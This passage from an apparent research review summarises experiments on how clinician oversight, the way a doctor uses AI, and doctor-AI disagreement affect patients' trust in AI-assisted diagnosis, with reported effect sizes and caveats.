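Zhu and colleagues report that including this information raised the probability that patients would trust a device more than its rival by 15.5 percentage points (12.6 to 18.4), and the probability that they would prefer to use it by 17.9 points (15.0 to 20.8). These effects are close to the 18.4 points for a clinician who is merely present. Either patients think explicit verification adds little to a clinician's presence, or the respondents in the rash experiment assumed that the clinician would check the diagnosis.

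The two experiments differ too much to settle this. Labels that didn't mention oversight didn't rule it out, and every label included an instruction to talk to your doctor if the app gave an alert. Some patients may have assumed that a doctor would check the result, which would make the measured effect too small. The patients were also volunteers from a health research registry, and 78% had at least a bachelor's degree.

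As in the rash experiment, oversight had a relatively stronger effect on choice than on trust. Of the eight features, it had the largest effect on which device patients would use, but the third largest on which they would trust, behind regulatory approval (19.3 points) and high performance (16.6 points). The intervals overlap, so the rankings could easily change in a new sample. Still, the two experiments together suggest that a clinician makes AI care more attractive partly for reasons other than trust in the AI's output.

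Responses to oversight also varied widely with patients' age and familiarity with AI. Information about oversight raised willingness to use the device by 30.1 points among people aged 55 or older and by about 13 points among younger adults. The effect was 25.3 points among patients who were at most somewhat familiar with AI, compared with 9.6 among those who knew it well. If familiarity causes this difference, demand for oversight may weaken as more people use AI. But older patients, who are among the heaviest users of healthcare, seem to want oversight most.

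### What patients would know and what they could choose

Respondents in the rash experiment were told how good the AI was, but Bracic and colleagues acknowledge that clinics seldom tell patients about an AI's performance, governance or training data. Patients who don't know how accurate the AI is can still see whether a clinician is in the room, so a clinician's presence may matter more in practice than it did alongside a clear statement that the AI outperforms specialists.

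The visits also cost the same, and the one with a clinician wasn't described as slower or harder to get. In places with few clinicians, patients may have to choose between an AI diagnosis today and an appointment in several weeks. W. Nicholson Price, a law professor and one of the researchers, warns in the University of Michigan release that health systems shouldn't assume clinicians will be available to oversee AI at each visit, or have the time, training or skill to do it. Bracic and colleagues argue that a strong preference for a clinician limits how far AI can extend care to patients who lack one.

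The experiment also used a mild case, a rash with three fairly benign possible explanations. Pew's respondents were more likely to want a final human review for diagnosis than for scheduling, so a clinician might matter more if the AI were looking for cancer. The experiment can't test this because it used the same rash throughout.

Respondents also could not turn down AI altogether, even though a doctor working without it was the first choice of most people in Kirchberger's survey. A respondent who dislikes all medical AI would still pick the visit with a clinician as the less bad option, and that choice would count as a preference for AI with a human in the loop.

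### When the alternative is a human specialist

An earlier experiment did let people avoid the AI. Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, surveyed 2,675 US adults in early 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Respondents imagined that their primary care doctor suspected leukaemia or sleep apnoea and offered them a choice between seeing a specialist and going to a clinic where the analysis would be done "entirely by a machine". With the sample weighted to match the US population, 52.9% chose the specialist and 47.1% chose the AI clinic.

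The researchers randomly varied eight details of the story and reported the effects as odds ratios. The odds are the number of people who choose the AI for each person who chooses the specialist, and an odds ratio above 1 means that a detail made people more likely to choose the AI. For example, an odds ratio of 1.5 would raise the share choosing the AI from 50% to 60%.

| What the story added | Odds ratio for choosing the AI | 95% interval |
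|---|---|---|
| The doctor explains that studies have proven the AI more accurate than specialists | 1.48 | 1.24 to 1.77 |
| A trained counsellor at the AI clinic interviews the patient for 45 minutes | 1.27 | 1.07 to 1.52 |
| The doctor recommends the AI clinic to all patients and has appointments ready | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |
| The doctor promises to explain the results and incorporate them into their own opinion | 0.88 | about 0.74 to 1.05 |

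(The last interval is calculated from the published standard error.)

Proof of accuracy would move an evenly split group to about 60% in favour of the AI. This 10-point shift is much smaller than the 32.5 points in the rash experiment, probably partly because Robertson and colleagues compared people who learned that the AI was more accurate with people who heard nothing about its accuracy, whereas Bracic and colleagues compared an excellent AI with an explicitly poor one. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to what a clinic could gain by telling patients about a good AI's accuracy. But in interviews with 24 patients before the experiment, most preferred an oncologist to an AI-driven lab even though the researchers had told them that the lab was more accurate.

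The doctor's promise to incorporate the results is the closest thing in this experiment to a human in the loop, and it did not make the AI more popular. Robertson and colleagues called this their most surprising result, because they had expected people to accept AI more readily as an input to their own doctor's decision. The wording of the promise could explain why the result seems to contradict the rash experiment. The doctor promised to explain and incorporate the results "from either clinic", so patients would get the same help if they chose Dr Williams. The promise therefore gave them no reason to switch to the AI, even if it made them trust both options more. The result suggests that a doctor's review of AI won't win over patients who can have a specialist's diagnosis reviewed in the same way, but it doesn't show that patients place no value on the review.

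In Robertson and colleagues' study, the severity of the illness had no detectable effect on the choice between an AI and a specialist (odds ratio 0.98), even though the doctor explained that leukaemia could be fatal and described sleep apnoea as a matter of comfort and lifestyle. This weakens the objection that the rash was too mild a case, but severity could still change how much patients want someone to check the AI.

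A doctor's recommendation would move an evenly split group to about 56% in favour of the AI. In the same scenario, the nurse had already confirmed that the AI clinic had appointments available, while seeing Dr Williams required a referral, so some people may have followed convenience more than advice. However, nearly all of the interviewed patients said they would rely heavily on their physician to decide whether to use AI, and Robertson and colleagues suspect that a real doctor would have more influence than an imaginary one. A doctor can recommend a system in this way without checking any of its diagnoses, and the doctor in the scenario gave no reason for the recommendation.

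## Experiments comparing a doctor, an AI, and the two together

Researchers can also keep a medical decision the same and randomly vary whether people believe a doctor, an AI or both made it. Each person usually reads only one version, whereas respondents in the choice experiments saw two visits side by side.

### Uniqueness neglect and a doctor in charge

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) showed that people resist medical AI even when it performs as well as a human provider. Participants were less likely to use a service provided by an AI, and they would pay more to switch from an AI to a comparable human than to switch the other way. *Patients’ Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care* (Esmaeilzadeh, Mirzaei and Dharanikota, 2021) cites their finding that 40% of people signed up for a diagnosis by a human provider and 26% for one by an AI.

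Other advantages can outweigh this resistance. *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2020) describes a conjoint experiment from the series in which people chose among three providers that differed in type (human or AI), accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and price ($20, $40 or $60). The type of provider mattered slightly more than accuracy and much more than price. Accuracy may have ranked lower than in the rash experiment because it varied by only six percentage points.

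People also disagreed a lot about AI providers. On the study's attractiveness scale, an AI scored 29.8 points below a human on average, with a standard deviation of 52.2. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of participants preferred the AI when accuracy and price were equal.

Longoni and colleagues attributed the resistance to uniqueness neglect, the worry that an AI will overlook what is different about each patient. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique. It disappeared when the AI's care was described as personalised, and when participants were deciding for someone else. Fear of errors alone can't easily explain that last result, because an AI's errors would harm another patient just as much. However, people may worry less about risks to others.

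Resistance also disappeared when the AI supported a human provider's decision instead of replacing it. This study is the most relevant in the series to human oversight, but descriptions of the doctor's role vary. HealthExec quotes a description of a human provider "who remains in charge of making the critical medical decision". Longoni and colleagues wrote in their 2020 article that participants were happy to use AI providers "if there was human oversight of their decisions". NYU Stern, the business school where Bonezzi works, refers to an automated provider that offered "additional input from a physician".

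A doctor who remains in charge and is assisted by AI is a different arrangement from human oversight of an AI's decisions, which is closer to AI with clinician review. If HealthExec's version is the most precise, the study shows that people accept AI when a doctor makes the decision. That would make it weaker support for Bonezzi's advice, in the NYU Stern release, that physicians should "verify and endorse" an AI's recommendations. The researchers also found no remaining reluctance, but this does not show that people trusted the two arrangements equally.

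### The same advice under three labels

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, tested an arrangement close to the one Bonezzi recommends, and adding the doctor didn't help. Participants read four short exchanges from a digital health platform, about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. Each had one question from a patient and one answer. Everyone read the same answers, but the researchers randomly varied the stated source:

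- "a licensed medical doctor" (the "human" label)
- "an AI-supported chatbot" (the "AI" label)
- "an AI-supported chatbot, revised and supplemented by a licensed medical doctor" (the "human + AI" label)

This is the wording from a question at the end of the second study, which checked whether participants remembered the source.

The first study had 1,050 participants, 350 for each label. They came from about 60 countries, most often South Africa, the United Kingdom and Poland, and their average age was 33. They rated the advice from 1 to 7 for reliability, empathy and how easy it was to understand.

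Reis and colleagues report the differences as Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. The table shows how much higher the ratings were under the "human" label, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Rating | "Human" compared with "AI" | "Human" compared with "human + AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.28 (0.13 to 0.43) | 0.29 (0.15 to 0.44) |
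| Empathy | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.26 (0.11 to 0.41) |

These effects are small. With a *d* of 0.28, a random person from the "human" group would give a higher rating than a random person from the "AI" group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The label had no detectable effect on how easy people found the advice to understand.

Adding a doctor to the AI made no detectable difference to any of the ratings. Small sample size is unlikely to be the main explanation. With 350 people per group and nearly identical averages, the data are hard to reconcile with a gain in reliability ratings of more than about 0.15 standard deviations, roughly half the drop caused by the AI label.

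The second study had 1,230 participants, 410 for each label, and its sample matched the UK population on age, gender and ethnicity. Ratings ran from 1 to 5 this time and showed the same pattern. Reis and colleagues also asked participants how willing they would be to follow the advice, which is a closer measure of reliance than a reliability rating. Participants were less willing under both labels that mentioned AI than under the doctor-only label, by at least 0.31 standard deviations.

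At the end, participants could save a fictitious link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers. The share who saved it was 19.3% for "human", 18.5% for "AI" and 22.9% for "human + AI", differences small enough to be due to chance. People may have been curious about the chatbot even though they were less willing to follow its advice.

These studies are the most direct evidence that a human in the loop doesn't always increase trust. In many other experiments, adding a clinician also gives the patient someone to talk to, but here the patient received the same text whether or not a doctor had revised it. Reis and colleagues also compared all three sources in one experiment, and the doctor and AI together were rated lower than the doctor alone and no higher than the AI alone.

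ChatGPT 3.5 drafted all the answers, and a physician edited them, added information and checked their accuracy, so the lower ratings didn't reflect worse advice. Only the "human + AI" label was accurate, but participants trusted the advice more when the researchers falsely attributed it to a doctor alone.

### Who makes the decision

The "human + AI" label described a doctor who edits a chatbot's answer. Participants weren't told whether the doctor had considered the patient's case independently, could have rejected the answer or would be responsible for a mistake. The phrase "revised and supplemented" might suggest that the doctor reviewed the answer carefully or only fixed a few sentences. The label also named the chatbot first, which may have led people to see the advice as the AI's.

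Only participants invited to save the link read a fuller description. For the combined label, it said that a licensed doctor reviewed every response and that responses "may be supplemented or revised if necessary". Participants had already rated the advice before reading this, so it couldn't affect their ratings.

Reis and colleagues acknowledge that framing may matter. They cite an experiment by Aoki (2021) in which people trusted a combination of human and AI significantly more when they were assured that humans would keep making the decisions.

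Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave the doctor a much clearer role. In May 2020, they surveyed 634 US adults with an acute or chronic illness and asked them to imagine one of three ways of getting care. Some imagined entering their symptoms into an AI application and receiving a diagnosis and treatment plan without a physician. Others imagined using the same kind of application, but with a physician who would check its recommendations, discard some and make the final decision. The rest imagined visiting a physician in person.

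Five questions measured trust, with a total score between 5 and 25. The average score was 16.0 for AI alone, 17.1 for AI with a physician and 18.4 for a physician alone.

The researchers reported no significant difference in trust between the two AI arrangements. However, they compared all six combinations of illness and care with the Scheffé test, which requires strong evidence for any one difference to be significant. When the acute and chronic groups are combined, trust is about 0.23 standard deviations higher with the physician (interval roughly 0.04 to 0.42, calculated from the published averages). This suggests a small benefit, but the result is less secure than one from a comparison the researchers had planned.

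Putting a physician in control of the AI did little to reduce the worries that oversight is supposed to address. Concern about who would be liable averaged 21.0 for AI alone, 21.4 for AI with a physician, and 18.4 for a physician alone. Concern about losing human contact followed the same pattern, averaging 17.3 for AI alone, 17.8 for AI with a physician, and 14.6 for a physician alone. Patients may have doubted that a physician who monitors an application would spend much time with them. They may also have found it harder to assign responsibility when either the physician or the AI could have caused a mistake.

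### What happens when doctors disclose AI

Pew found that most Americans want their providers to tell them about any use of AI, but doctors who do so may lose some of their patients' trust. In January 2025, Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 1,276 US adults fictitious advertisements for family doctors (*Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The advertisements either didn't mention AI or mentioned that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment.

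| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | No mention of AI | Administrative AI | Diagnostic AI | Therapeutic AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to make an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Every use of AI lowered every rating significantly, but the three uses didn't differ significantly from each other. AI that handles paperwork can't misdiagnose anyone, so fear of a wrong diagnosis can't fully explain the lower ratings. Patients might worry about their data, or expect a doctor who mentions AI in one part of the practice to use it in others. They may also dislike a doctor who treats AI as a selling point. Patients might react differently to a doctor who explains during an appointment why a tool is useful. Reis and colleagues recommend such explanations but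 didn't test them.

The loss of trust was modest. Doctors who advertised diagnostic AI scored 0.26 points lower on trustworthiness (*d* of 0.30), and their average was still above the middle of the scale. Willingness to make an appointment fell further, by 0.45 points (*d* of 0.40). In Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues' study, AI under a physician's control likewise lowered trust by about 0.28 standard deviations and intention to use the service by about 0.48, compared with an ordinary visit. A person who slightly prefers a doctor without AI can easily book with someone else, so a small difference in trust may lead to a larger difference in choices.

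Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, also found that Americans preferred human expertise alone, regardless of political party or demographic group. The gap in trust was smaller among people who used AI more often. It appeared larger among people who said they knew more about AI, but that could be due to chance. Using AI may therefore reassure patients more than information about it does, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to use it.

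Dutch patients reacted less to a doctor's use of AI. *The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust* (Zondag, Rozestraten and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 398 current and former patients of a university hospital in Utrecht in April 2019. Some imagined being the parent of a baby in intensive care with possible sepsis. Others imagined having rheumatoid arthritis and discussing their medication. In each case, a physician recommended a treatment with or without AI support, and patients rated the physician's competence, integrity and benevolence from 1 to 7.

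In the arthritis case, the median was 6.0 on all three ratings, with or without AI. In the sepsis case, the median integrity rating was 6.3 without AI and 6.0 with it, and the median competence rating was 5.8 without AI and 5.6 with it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

This result is weaker evidence of no effect than it seems. The published test statistics imply that if one patient were picked at random from each group, the patient from the group without AI would have rated the baby's physician higher on integrity about 58% of the time. The effect on reliability in Reis and colleagues' first study was the same size. But with only about 92 people in each group, a study would miss an effect of this size about half the time.

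Women accounted for the drop in the sepsis case. Their median rating of the physician's competence was 6.0 without AI and 5.4 with it, while men's ratings showed no significant change. Zondag and colleagues suggest that women may be more averse to risk or more aware of gender bias in AI. However, they examined five patient characteristics, three ratings and two cases. That allows 30 comparisons, and one or two would probably look significant by chance. The result for women needs to be repeated in a new sample before anyone relies on it.

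### When the doctor defers to the AI

*More AI, Less Care-Seeking* (2026), an experiment with 2,790 adults in China, varied whether a doctor used AI to sort records or followed whatever it recommended. Participants imagined seeing Dr Zhang, a family doctor with 15 years of experience, about a persistent headache. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how willing they would be to continue treatment with Dr Zhang.

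The AI was either a general-purpose large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT, or one described as a medical model. Another group read about Dr Zhang working without AI.

| What the AI did | What Dr Zhang told the patient | Willingness, general LLM | Willingness, medical LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised records | "I will make the decision" | 5.24 | 5.58 |
| Suggested a diagnosis | "The AI's suggestion makes sense, but I need to confirm it" | 5.19 | 5.38 |
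| Produced the plan | "I decided to follow the AI's plan completely" | 4.16 | 4.66 |

Willingness was 5.94 when Dr Zhang used no AI. As with the advertisements, it was lower even when the doctor used AI only for administrative work. Having the AI suggest a diagnosis rather than organise records made little further difference if Dr Zhang insisted on confirming the diagnosis. When the doctor simply followed the AI, willingness fell by about a further point with the general model and 0.7 with the medical one.

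All of these versions nominally had a human in the loop. In the last one, Dr Zhang could have rejected the plan but chose not to. Patients seem to care whether a doctor uses that power, so telling them that a doctor "reviewed" the AI's output may not reassure them much if they suspect the doctor just agreed with it. They would seldom find out, though, because few doctors would say they had relied completely on AI.

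The size of each drop is uncertain. Averaged across the two models, willingness was about 0.5, 0.7 and 1.5 points below the level without AI as the AI's role grew. In the published regression, which adjusts for participants' characteristics, the drops were 0.68, 1.05 and 1.27 points. The adjustment should have changed little, because the article reports that random assignment produced similar groups. Both sets of figures show that patients were least willing when the doctor deferred to the AI, but the fall at that point is much sharper in the averages than in the regression.

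The medical model did better at each level, but after adjustment its overall advantage was 0.15 points and not statistically significant. The researchers also recruited participants by asking people to pass the survey on to others they knew. Two-thirds of the sample were women, 79% lived in cities and 69% had a bachelor's degree, so the averages may not apply to Chinese patients in general.

### Trust when people don't know the source

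People may distrust the AI label but like an AI's advice. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (*NEJM AI*, 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had people rate medical answers without telling them who had written each one. The 2024 preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, describes the experiments in detail.

The researchers took 150 patient questions, with doctors' replies, from the online platform HealthTap and had GPT-3, an older LLM, answer the same questions. Four physicians rated the accuracy of 56% of GPT-3's answers as high and 44% as low. The low group included answers that most of the physicians called only "maybe" accurate, so a low rating did not always mean an answer was wrong.

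In one experiment, 98 people tried to tell whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than guessing, but were fairly confident in their choices. In another, 96 people rated answers without knowing their source.

| Answer | Called valid | Trustworthiness, 1 to 5 | Would follow the advice, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
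| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants trusted accurate AI answers significantly more than doctors' answers, and trusted inaccurate AI answers about as much as doctors' answers. Their trust was poorly calibrated, since it differed by only 0.2 points between answers that physicians judged accurate and those they judged inaccurate. Participants found the AI's answers easier to understand, and some of the doctors' replies were hastily written, with typing errors and abbreviations. The results therefore probably reflect the clarity of the writing more than patients' general view of AI and doctors.

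In a third experiment, labels reversed part of this preference. Researchers told 100 people that the answers came from a "Doctor", an "AI" or a "Doctor assisted by AI", but assigned these labels at random. Participants trusted accurate AI answers more with the "Doctor" label than with either of the other two. The label had no detectable effect on trust in inaccurate AI answers, but with only about 33 people per label, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

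This agrees with Reis and colleagues' results, even though "Doctor assisted by AI" puts the doctor first. It also shows that hiding the source would be a poor way to solve the problem of trust, because people who don't know an answer came from an AI may trust it more but can't tell when it is wrong.

Labels also affected physicians' ratings. Three physicians who knew the source of each answer rated AI answers well below doctors' answers for accuracy and completeness, while six who didn't know found no significant difference. Reviewers may therefore judge an AI's output too harshly, as well as accept it too readily.

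### How the results fit together

The table groups the experiments by comparison and gives effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean that people preferred the doctor and AI together to the doctor or AI alone, and negative numbers mean the opposite. The effects for Esmaeilzadeh, Zondag and the Chinese experiment are calculated from published averages or test statistics.

| Study | Outcome | Effect of the combination |
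|---|---|---|
| **Compared with AI alone** | | |
| Reis and colleagues, 2024 | Reliability and empathy | About 0 |
| Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Trust | +0.23 |
| Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Intention to use | +0.15 |
| Shekar and colleagues | Trust in accurate AI answers | No significant difference reported |
| **Compared with a doctor alone** | | |
| Longoni and colleagues | Willingness to use care | No reluctance detected |
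| Reis and colleagues, 2024 | Reliability | −0.29 |
| Reis and colleagues, 2024 | Willingness to follow advice | −0.31 or stronger |
| Reis and colleagues, 2025 | Trustworthiness of the doctor | −0.26 to −0.32 |
| Reis and colleagues, 2025 | Willingness to make an appointment | −0.28 to −0.41 |
| Chen and Cui | Trust | Lower with AI |
| Zondag and colleagues, sepsis | Integrity of the doctor | −0.28, not significant |
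| Zondag and colleagues, arthritis | Competence, integrity, benevolence | About 0 |
| Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Trust | −0.28 |
| Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Intention to use | −0.48 |
| Shekar and colleagues | Trust in accurate AI answers | Lower with AI |
| *More AI, Less Care-Seeking*, doctor decides or confirms | Willingness to stay with the doctor | −0.30 to −0.56 |
| *More AI, Less Care-Seeking*, doctor defers | Willingness to stay with the doctor | −0.88 to −1.13 |

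People usually trust a doctor who uses AI less than a doctor alone, by around 0.3 standard deviations. In Madanay's lung-scan experiment, however, adding an AI made no detectable difference. Its participants could judge a specific recommendation from a radiologist who had looked at the scan. People who saw an advertisement knew little about the doctor, so one sentence about AI influenced them more. The effect of adding AI could also depend on whether the doctor reads the scan before seeing the AI's result, and whether the two agree.

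Longoni and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with the others. Keeping a doctor in charge may not be enough to remove the resistance, since willingness still fell when Dr Zhang was in charge and the AI only organised records. Longoni and colleagues compared an AI that only supports a human provider with one that could replace the provider, which may have made the supporting AI seem reassuring. In the Chinese experiment, the alternative was a doctor who relied on "personal experience and manual review".

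The results for adding a doctor to an AI conflict less than they appear to. Reis and colleagues' data are consistent with a benefit of up to about 0.15 standard deviations, and Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues' data with one as small as 0.04, so the true effect could be slightly positive in both. A physician who discards recommendations and makes the final decision could also earn more trust than one who revises a chatbot's text.

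Reis and colleagues' results conflict more with the rash experiment and the West Health-Gallup survey, where involving a doctor made AI care much more appealing. In both, people could see AI with and without a doctor, so the doctor's involvement stood out. Reis and colleagues showed each participant only one label, so those who read about a chatbot with a doctor had no unreviewed chatbot to compare it with, and may have compared it with the doctor they would normally ask.

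Patients in a clinic are often in the same position. If the clinic tells them that a doctor has reviewed an AI's diagnosis, they hear about the AI and the review together, and may never have considered an AI diagnosis without a doctor. The side-by-side results are a better guide when patients have both options, such as an app that answers immediately and a paid service in which a doctor checks the answer.

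## Experiments on how the doctor uses the AI

The results for Dr Zhang suggest that patients care how a doctor uses the AI, as well as whether a doctor is involved. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) tested this in two experiments that varied what the AI did and when the doctor looked at its output (*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*).

### Marking the image or suggesting a diagnosis

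Participants imagined four visits to an eye clinic: a screening for diabetic retinopathy, an emergency with a detached retina, a check that used images of the retina to predict health risks, and a follow-up for glaucoma. The doctor made the final decision in every version but reached it in one of three ways:

- The doctor analysed the images without AI.
- An AI highlighted features in the images, and the doctor worked out the diagnosis ("descriptive" AI).
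- An AI highlighted features and also suggested a preliminary diagnosis, which the doctor reviewed ("diagnostic" AI).

Each participant read about the same kind of support in all four visits, so nobody could compare one kind with another. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. The first experiment had 489 participants in Germany, who gave these average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

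| Rating | No AI | Descriptive AI | Diagnostic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the medical decisions | 5.28 | 5.37 | 5.00 |
| Trustworthiness of the provider | 5.33 | 5.40 | 4.93 |
| Uniqueness neglect | 2.96 | 2.93 | 3.24 |
| Willingness to follow the advice | 5.55 | 5.62 | 5.42 |

Trust was significantly lower with diagnostic AI than with descriptive AI or no AI. It was about 0.3 standard deviations lower than with no AI (calculated from the published test statistic), similar to the drop in most experiments that compared a doctor using AI with a doctor alone. Descriptive AI caused no detectable drop. Participants may therefore object less to a computer analysing their images than to one proposing a diagnosis before the doctor has reached one.

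That explanation doesn't fit the findings of Reis and colleagues, whose participants trusted a doctor somewhat less even when the advertisement mentioned administrative AI. But the eye-clinic participants learned more about what the software did and what the doctor still did. They were also about 20 years younger on average, and younger people tend to be more accepting of AI.

When the AI suggested a diagnosis, participants also worried more that the provider would overlook their unique circumstances. This result is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included people who had misremembered what the AI did.

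Willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between the three versions. Every visit ended with a worrying result and a recommendation to act, so people may have followed the advice to be safe, even if they disliked how the doctor had reached it. Advice to do nothing would be a harder test of patients' trust. Differences were also harder to detect because ratings were bunched near the top of the scale.

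In their written answers, many participants described automation bias without using the term. One imagined that a stressed doctor "might only tell the patient the AI recommendation", even if it was wrong, to get through the day's work. Another wanted the AI to sort the images and leave the evaluation to the doctor. Schaffernak and colleagues conclude that patients expect diagnostic AI to make worse judgements than a doctor would, and expect its mistakes to influence the doctor more than a highlighted image could.

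Some participants proposed a remedy, which was for the doctor to state or record a diagnosis first and see the AI's afterwards.

### A doctor who judges the case first

The second experiment, with 570 participants, tested that remedy. In the "concurrent" versions, the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, as in the first experiment. In the "sequential" versions, the doctor assessed the images and told the patient the result before consulting the AI.

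| Rating | No AI | Descriptive, concurrent | Descriptive, sequential | Diagnostic, concurrent | Diagnostic, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the medical decisions | 5.17 | 5.51 | 5.54 | 4.87 | 5.35 |
| Trustworthiness of the provider | 5.28 | 5.51 | 5.51 | 4.86 | 5.36 |
| Uniqueness neglect | 2.93 | 2.79 | 2.89 | 3.46 | 3.07 |
| Willingness to follow the advice | 5.54 | 5.89 | 5.84 | 5.38 | 5.67 |

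Having the doctor judge the case before consulting the AI raised trust in a decision made with diagnostic AI by 0.48 points, from below the level without AI to slightly above it. With descriptive AI, the order made almost no difference. These results would fit a fear among participants that an early suggestion would sway the doctor, because descriptive AI highlights the image without suggesting a diagnosis.

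In the sequential versions, trust was 0.19 points lower with diagnostic AI than with descriptive AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Given the published standard errors, the true gap could be anywhere from zero to 0.4 points. The order of reading clearly helped, but it may not have removed the whole penalty.

Participants also trusted both versions with descriptive AI significantly more than a doctor without AI, by about a third of a point. Schaffernak and colleagues had predicted no difference between no AI and concurrent descriptive AI, and the first experiment had found none, so this advantage needs another test. Still, it is a rare case of people trusting a doctor's decision more with AI than without it. Some participants liked the idea of a "safety net" for anything the doctor overlooked.

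Willingness to follow the advice varied more than in the first experiment. It was about half a point lower with concurrent diagnostic AI than with descriptive AI, but not significantly lower than with no AI.

Unlike the concurrent doctor, the sequential doctor both thought independently and said so. One participant found the AI reassuring "only because the doctors stated their diagnosis beforehand". Patients usually can't see this order, so a clinic using it would probably have to tell them about it to gain their trust. Even then, some would miss it. The researchers excluded 108 of the 850 participants because they couldn't correctly say whether the doctor had given an opinion before consulting the AI. Including everyone who failed such checks didn't change the main pattern.

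Most participants in both experiments were in their twenties, about 70% were women, and many were employees studying part-time. Glaucoma and diabetic retinopathy mostly affect older people, who might react differently. However, the effects were similar across the four visits, from a routine screening to an emergency. Trials with clinicians are needed to determine whether reading first also makes doctors more accurate.

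### When the doctor and the AI disagree

Schaffernak and colleagues never told participants what the AI had found. An independent doctor will sometimes disagree with the AI, and patients who like independence in principle may not like it when this happens.

Madanay tested this in the lung-scan experiment, where two other groups of the 1,606 US adults read about a disagreement between the AI and the radiologist. In one group's version, the AI measured a nodule at 7 millimetres, put the risk of cancer at 1% to 2% and recommended waiting six months, while the radiologist measured it at 9 millimetres, put the risk at 5% to 15% and recommended another type of scan immediately. In the other group's version, the two readings were swapped.

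| What participants read | Agreement with the radiologist (1 to 6) | Chose the radiologist's plan | Rating of the radiologist (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone, advises waiting | 4.57 | 63.0% | 7.45 |
| Radiologist and AI both advise waiting | 4.55 | 63.3% | 7.55 |
| Radiologist advises more testing than the AI | 4.63 | 64.5% | 7.58 |
| Radiologist advises less testing than the AI | 4.01 | 47.9% | 6.82 |

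In every version where the radiologist recommended waiting, the finding and the advice were the same. People were less willing to accept the advice only when they knew that an AI had recommended doing more, and fewer than half of them then chose to wait.

Choosing the immediate scan may have been prudent. A patient who gives both readings equal weight would put the risk of cancer at around 6%, within the range that called for immediate imaging in this scenario. But prudence doesn't explain why people also thought less of the radiologist as a provider and were less likely to recommend the radiologist to family and friends (6.47 out of 10, compared with at least 7.24 in the other groups). They apparently treated the disagreement as evidence about the radiologist's competence, although they had no information about how accurate either the radiologist or the AI was.

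Madanay concludes that participants did not penalise radiologists who recommended more testing than the AI. The experiment can't fully establish this, because no group read about a radiologist who recommended an immediate scan without any AI. If such a radiologist would have scored 4.9, for example, then disagreeing with the AI lowered the radiologist's score by about 0.3 points here too.

*Who is Trusted for a Second Opinion?* (Detjen, Densky and colleagues, 2025) found a similar tendency towards more testing in a breast-screening experiment with 339 people. When the AI and the physician both recommended a biopsy, 99% of participants followed the advice, but when both advised against one, 25% still wanted it. When the two disagreed, 97% followed the physician, but 66% followed the AI when it recommended the biopsy. These figures are compatible only if the 97% refers to cases in which the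 physician recommended the biopsy.

If that reading is right, an AI's recommendation raised the share of participants choosing a biopsy from 25% to 66%, even though the physician advised against it. Yet participants said they generally trusted physicians more than AI. Detjen and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion. Someone who doubts an AI may still not want to ignore its warning about cancer.

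Doctors also gain little when the AI agrees with them. Agreement made no significant difference to any of the ratings in Madanay's study. *When AI Disagrees* describes an experiment in which 135 people had a stress-management session with a simulated doctor, who then offered to consult an AI assistant. Agreement made the recommendation more credible but also made the doctor seem lazier, while disagreement increased uncertainty and so reduced trust. A large language model played the doctor, though, so participants may have felt they were watching one AI system consult another.

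### Patients who want more or less treatment

Average results don't show the large differences between patients who generally want as much medical care as possible ("maximisers") and those who prefer to avoid it unless it is necessary ("minimisers"). Madanay identified them with two questions, one about waiting versus taking action and one about doing only what is necessary versus everything possible. About 40% of participants were maximisers, 19% were minimisers and the rest were in between.

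When the radiologist recommended more testing than the AI, maximisers agreed with the radiologist 0.82 points more than the middle group did, and minimisers agreed 0.43 points less. Average agreement was close to that in the other experimental groups partly because these reactions offset each other. If the shares of maximisers and minimisers were reversed, the average would fall from 4.63 to roughly 4.4. A doctor who orders more tests than the AI suggests could therefore lose some patients' confidence even if the average patient doesn't mind.

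When the radiologist recommended less testing, maximisers agreed 0.47 points less than the middle group. Minimisers did not agree significantly more than the middle group, even though the recommendation matched their preference for less care. Madanay offers two explanations. Minimisers may have thought the AI more accurate and sided with it whether the radiologist recommended more or less testing, which would be a patient's version of automation bias. Or the mention of a 5% to 15% risk of cancer may have frightened them into wanting the scan.

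The preference for more or less care did not significantly affect agreement when the radiologist advised waiting without AI, or when the AI also advised waiting. Maximisers seem to have accepted the delay unless they learned that an AI recommended acting at once.

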